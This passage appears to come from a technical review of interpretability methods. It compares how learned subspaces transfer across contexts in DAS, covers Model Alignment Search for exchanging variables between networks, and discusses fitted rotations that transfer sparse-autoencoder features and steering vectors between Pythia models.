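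A random subspace of rank 8 changed the answer in 28% to 38% of cases. The transfer index is therefore scaled so that 0 is the success rate of a random subspace and 1 is that of the learned subspace in its own context. If these rates are 38% and 100%, and the learned subspace succeeds in 83% of cases in other contexts, the index is (83 − 38)/(100 − 38), or 0.73.

| Model | Success in own context | Success in other contexts | Transfer index (range over three seeds) |
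|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 81–85% | 0.73 (0.67–0.78) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 100% | 92% | 0.89 (0.88–0.89) |
| Falcon3-3B | 100% | 79–84% | 0.71 (0.66–0.74) |

Steele and colleagues decided in advance that an index of 0.7 or more would count as one shared mechanism. The averages for all three model families meet this threshold, but in Qwen and Falcon3 the range over seeds includes values below it. Transfer is well above chance in all three families but incomplete in at least two.

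Subspaces trained on paintings were the exception in all three models, transferring less well than the others. Subspaces trained on the past also controlled statements about the future, with success rates of 81% to 90%, compared with 27% to 33% for random subspaces. This agreement across families is more informative than the similar averages because it concerns how particular contexts relate to one another.

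All the contexts used the same four colors, so a subspace that carried only a color might also have transferred. To check this, Steele and colleagues took the source state from a painting sentence with a different color. If the subspace carried the color, the model should have given the source's color. It did so in at most 13% of cases and otherwise switched to the color that the base prompt assigned to the painting, so the subspace mostly selects a context. They ran this check only in Qwen models and only for paintings.

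Transfer can also depend on the word at which the swap takes place. Steele and colleagues compared what a character believes now with what the character used to believe, in larger instruction-tuned models. At the position where the model selects a belief, each subspace controlled its own case perfectly and had no effect on the other. At the color word in Qwen2.5-14B, a subspace trained on one case recovered at least 90% of the possible effect on the other. Two contexts can therefore share the representation of a value but not the mechanism that selects it, so a claim that they share a variable has to specify where they share it.

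### Moving a variable between networks

None of these tests moves anything from one model to another. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, extends DAS to do this. The method gives each network its own rotation, with an overall scaling, and trains the rotations so that the first k rotated coordinates carry the same information in every network. To place a variable from network A into network B, it rotates both states, copies the k shared coordinates from A to B, and reverses B's rotation:

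new state of B = Q_B⁻¹[(I − D)Q_B h_B + DQ_A h_A]

Here h_A and h_B are the two states, Q_A and Q_B are the rotations with their scaling, and D keeps the first k coordinates and sets the others to zero. The rest of B's state does not change.

The three-number example from earlier shows how this works. Let A be the original model and B its rotated copy. The source state (3, 4, 2) in A has the value 5 along A's direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). The base state (0, 1, 2) in B has the value 0.6 along B's direction (−0.8, 0.6, 0). Replacing 0.6 with 5 gives (−3.52, 3.64, 2), the same state that a swap within B produces. The swap uses only the values along the two directions, so the experimenter doesn't have to compare the directions themselves.

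Training uses swaps between the networks in both directions and swaps within each network. The networks' weights stay fixed, and the loss measures whether the output after a swap is the one the variable predicts. The within-network swaps encourage the shared coordinates to carry only information that each network uses. Grant scores a pair of networks on new inputs by the direction that performs worst, so a map that works from A to B but not from B to A counts as a failure.

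This makes the test stricter than model stitching, an older method that maps the whole state of one network into another. Stitching replaces the receiving network's entire state, so the map can draw on information that the first network never uses, and it needs to find only one adequate state for each output. In small counting networks, stitching was nearly perfect with a map of rank 2, while Model Alignment Search, like DAS within one network, needed about four dimensions to do well. Model Alignment Search also needs only one rotation per network, so comparing ten networks takes ten matrices instead of the 90 needed for one-way stitching.

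Most of the networks were small and learned to count. They saw up to 20 items followed by a signal, then had to produce one response per item. Some were GRUs, which read one token at a time and carry a single state forward, and others were two-layer transformers. Two GRUs trained from different seeds could exchange states successfully. Exchanges between GRUs and transformers worked poorly, even though their states were fairly similar by common measures. Earlier work had shown that such transformers recompute the count at each step, so changing one state does not change the count they use later.

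Grant also compared GRUs trained on different counting tasks. Some had to round the count to the nearest multiple of three, and others had to give its remainder after division by four. DAS found a single number variable in each network, but exchanging that variable with the GRUs trained on plain counting worked less well than DAS within a single network. A number controls the answer in all these networks, but they encode it differently, which fits the shared-function view. Successful DAS searches in two models therefore do not establish that the models have an exchangeable subspace.

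The only large models in the study are fine-tuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen. Grant trained some copies to produce toxic text and others to avoid it. Swapping states between toxic copies was more accurate than swapping them between toxic and non-toxic copies, while non-toxic copies showed no significant difference. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights, so this experiment does not test whether a variable can be swapped between separately pretrained models. The swapped subspace also covered all behaviorally relevant information rather than one named variable.

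A failed exchange can mean that the networks differ or that training did not find the right rotations. A successful exchange carries some of the risks of DAS, since this method also trains on the output. Grant notes that the method cannot guarantee that it removes activity that plays no part in the model's normal behavior. Training in only one direction is particularly unreliable. When Grant trained on swaps into only one of two networks, the map did not work well in reverse unless the loss also pulled the altered states toward recorded ones.

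### A rotation between separately trained models

For each pair of the nine Pythia-70M models, McCann fitted the rotation described earlier to best match the two models' states on one batch of text, without training on the output. With that rotation, an autoencoder's explained variance on the other model was at most 0.025 lower than on its own model, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Because the fit uses whole states and no task, it cannot succeed by pushing the model toward a desired answer.

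Without the rotation, the autoencoders failed on each other's states, even though their features looked alike by a standard measure. For 98% of the features in one autoencoder, the other had a feature whose output direction had a cosine above 0.5 with the first, and the best matches had an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. McCann concludes that matching output directions is a misleading test of universality, because an autoencoder also has to detect its features in the state.

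The high cosines are hard to reconcile with a random rotation, though. In a state of 512 numbers, the best match among several thousand unrelated directions would have a cosine of about 0.2. If the second model's features were randomly rotated versions of the first model's, their unrotated directions should match no better than that. Something else, such as the autoencoders' starting weights, may have made the directions similar. The reconstruction results are therefore stronger evidence for the rotation than the cosines are.

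McCann also tested steering vectors. A steering vector is the difference between the average states for two groups of inputs, and adding it to a state shifts the model's behavior. McCann reports that the fitted rotation transfers these vectors to another model without retraining. Transfer was clean where shared output weights fixed a vector's direction, partial where the vector overlapped with the rotated part of the space, and inverted otherwise. In Pythia, where the seeds share neither input nor output weights, it was always inverted.

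A random rotation does not fully explain this result. Unrelated directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, so an unrotated vector should have almost no effect in another model, rather than a consistently opposite one. The steering results support the warning that a raw direction cannot be reused in another model, but they are weaker evidence about the exact relation between the two models.

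The same account held for checkpoints of a single training run. A direction found early in training may therefore fail later because the coordinates have rotated, even if the model still represents the variable in an equivalent way. If a DAS direction from step 10,000 failed at step 143,000, an experimenter could not tell whether the coordinates had rotated or the representation had changed without first fitting a rotation between the checkpoints.

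McCann's result shows that the two models' states are broadly similar. If a rotation matches the states of two models, it also preserves the number of dimensions and the angles between directions. But McCann did not test whether a DAS subspace for a particular variable keeps its effect after the rotation. Small errors in the overall match could matter for a variable that accounts for little of the variation in the state. Grant did exchange particular variables, but in small networks trained only to count or do arithmetic.

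Neither study exchanges anything between separately pretrained language models with more than 70 million parameters, or between families such as Llama and Qwen. McCann says that models with at least 10 billion parameters remain to be tested. The ten training runs of Pythia 410M would be an easier next step, since they share an architecture and training text. An experimenter could fit a rotation between two runs on ordinary text, use it to transfer a direction for subject number, and compare the effect of that direction with the effect of one trained in the receiving model. A single rotation cannot match models of different widths, but Model Alignment Search could still compare them, since it only requires the shared subspace to have the same size in each model.
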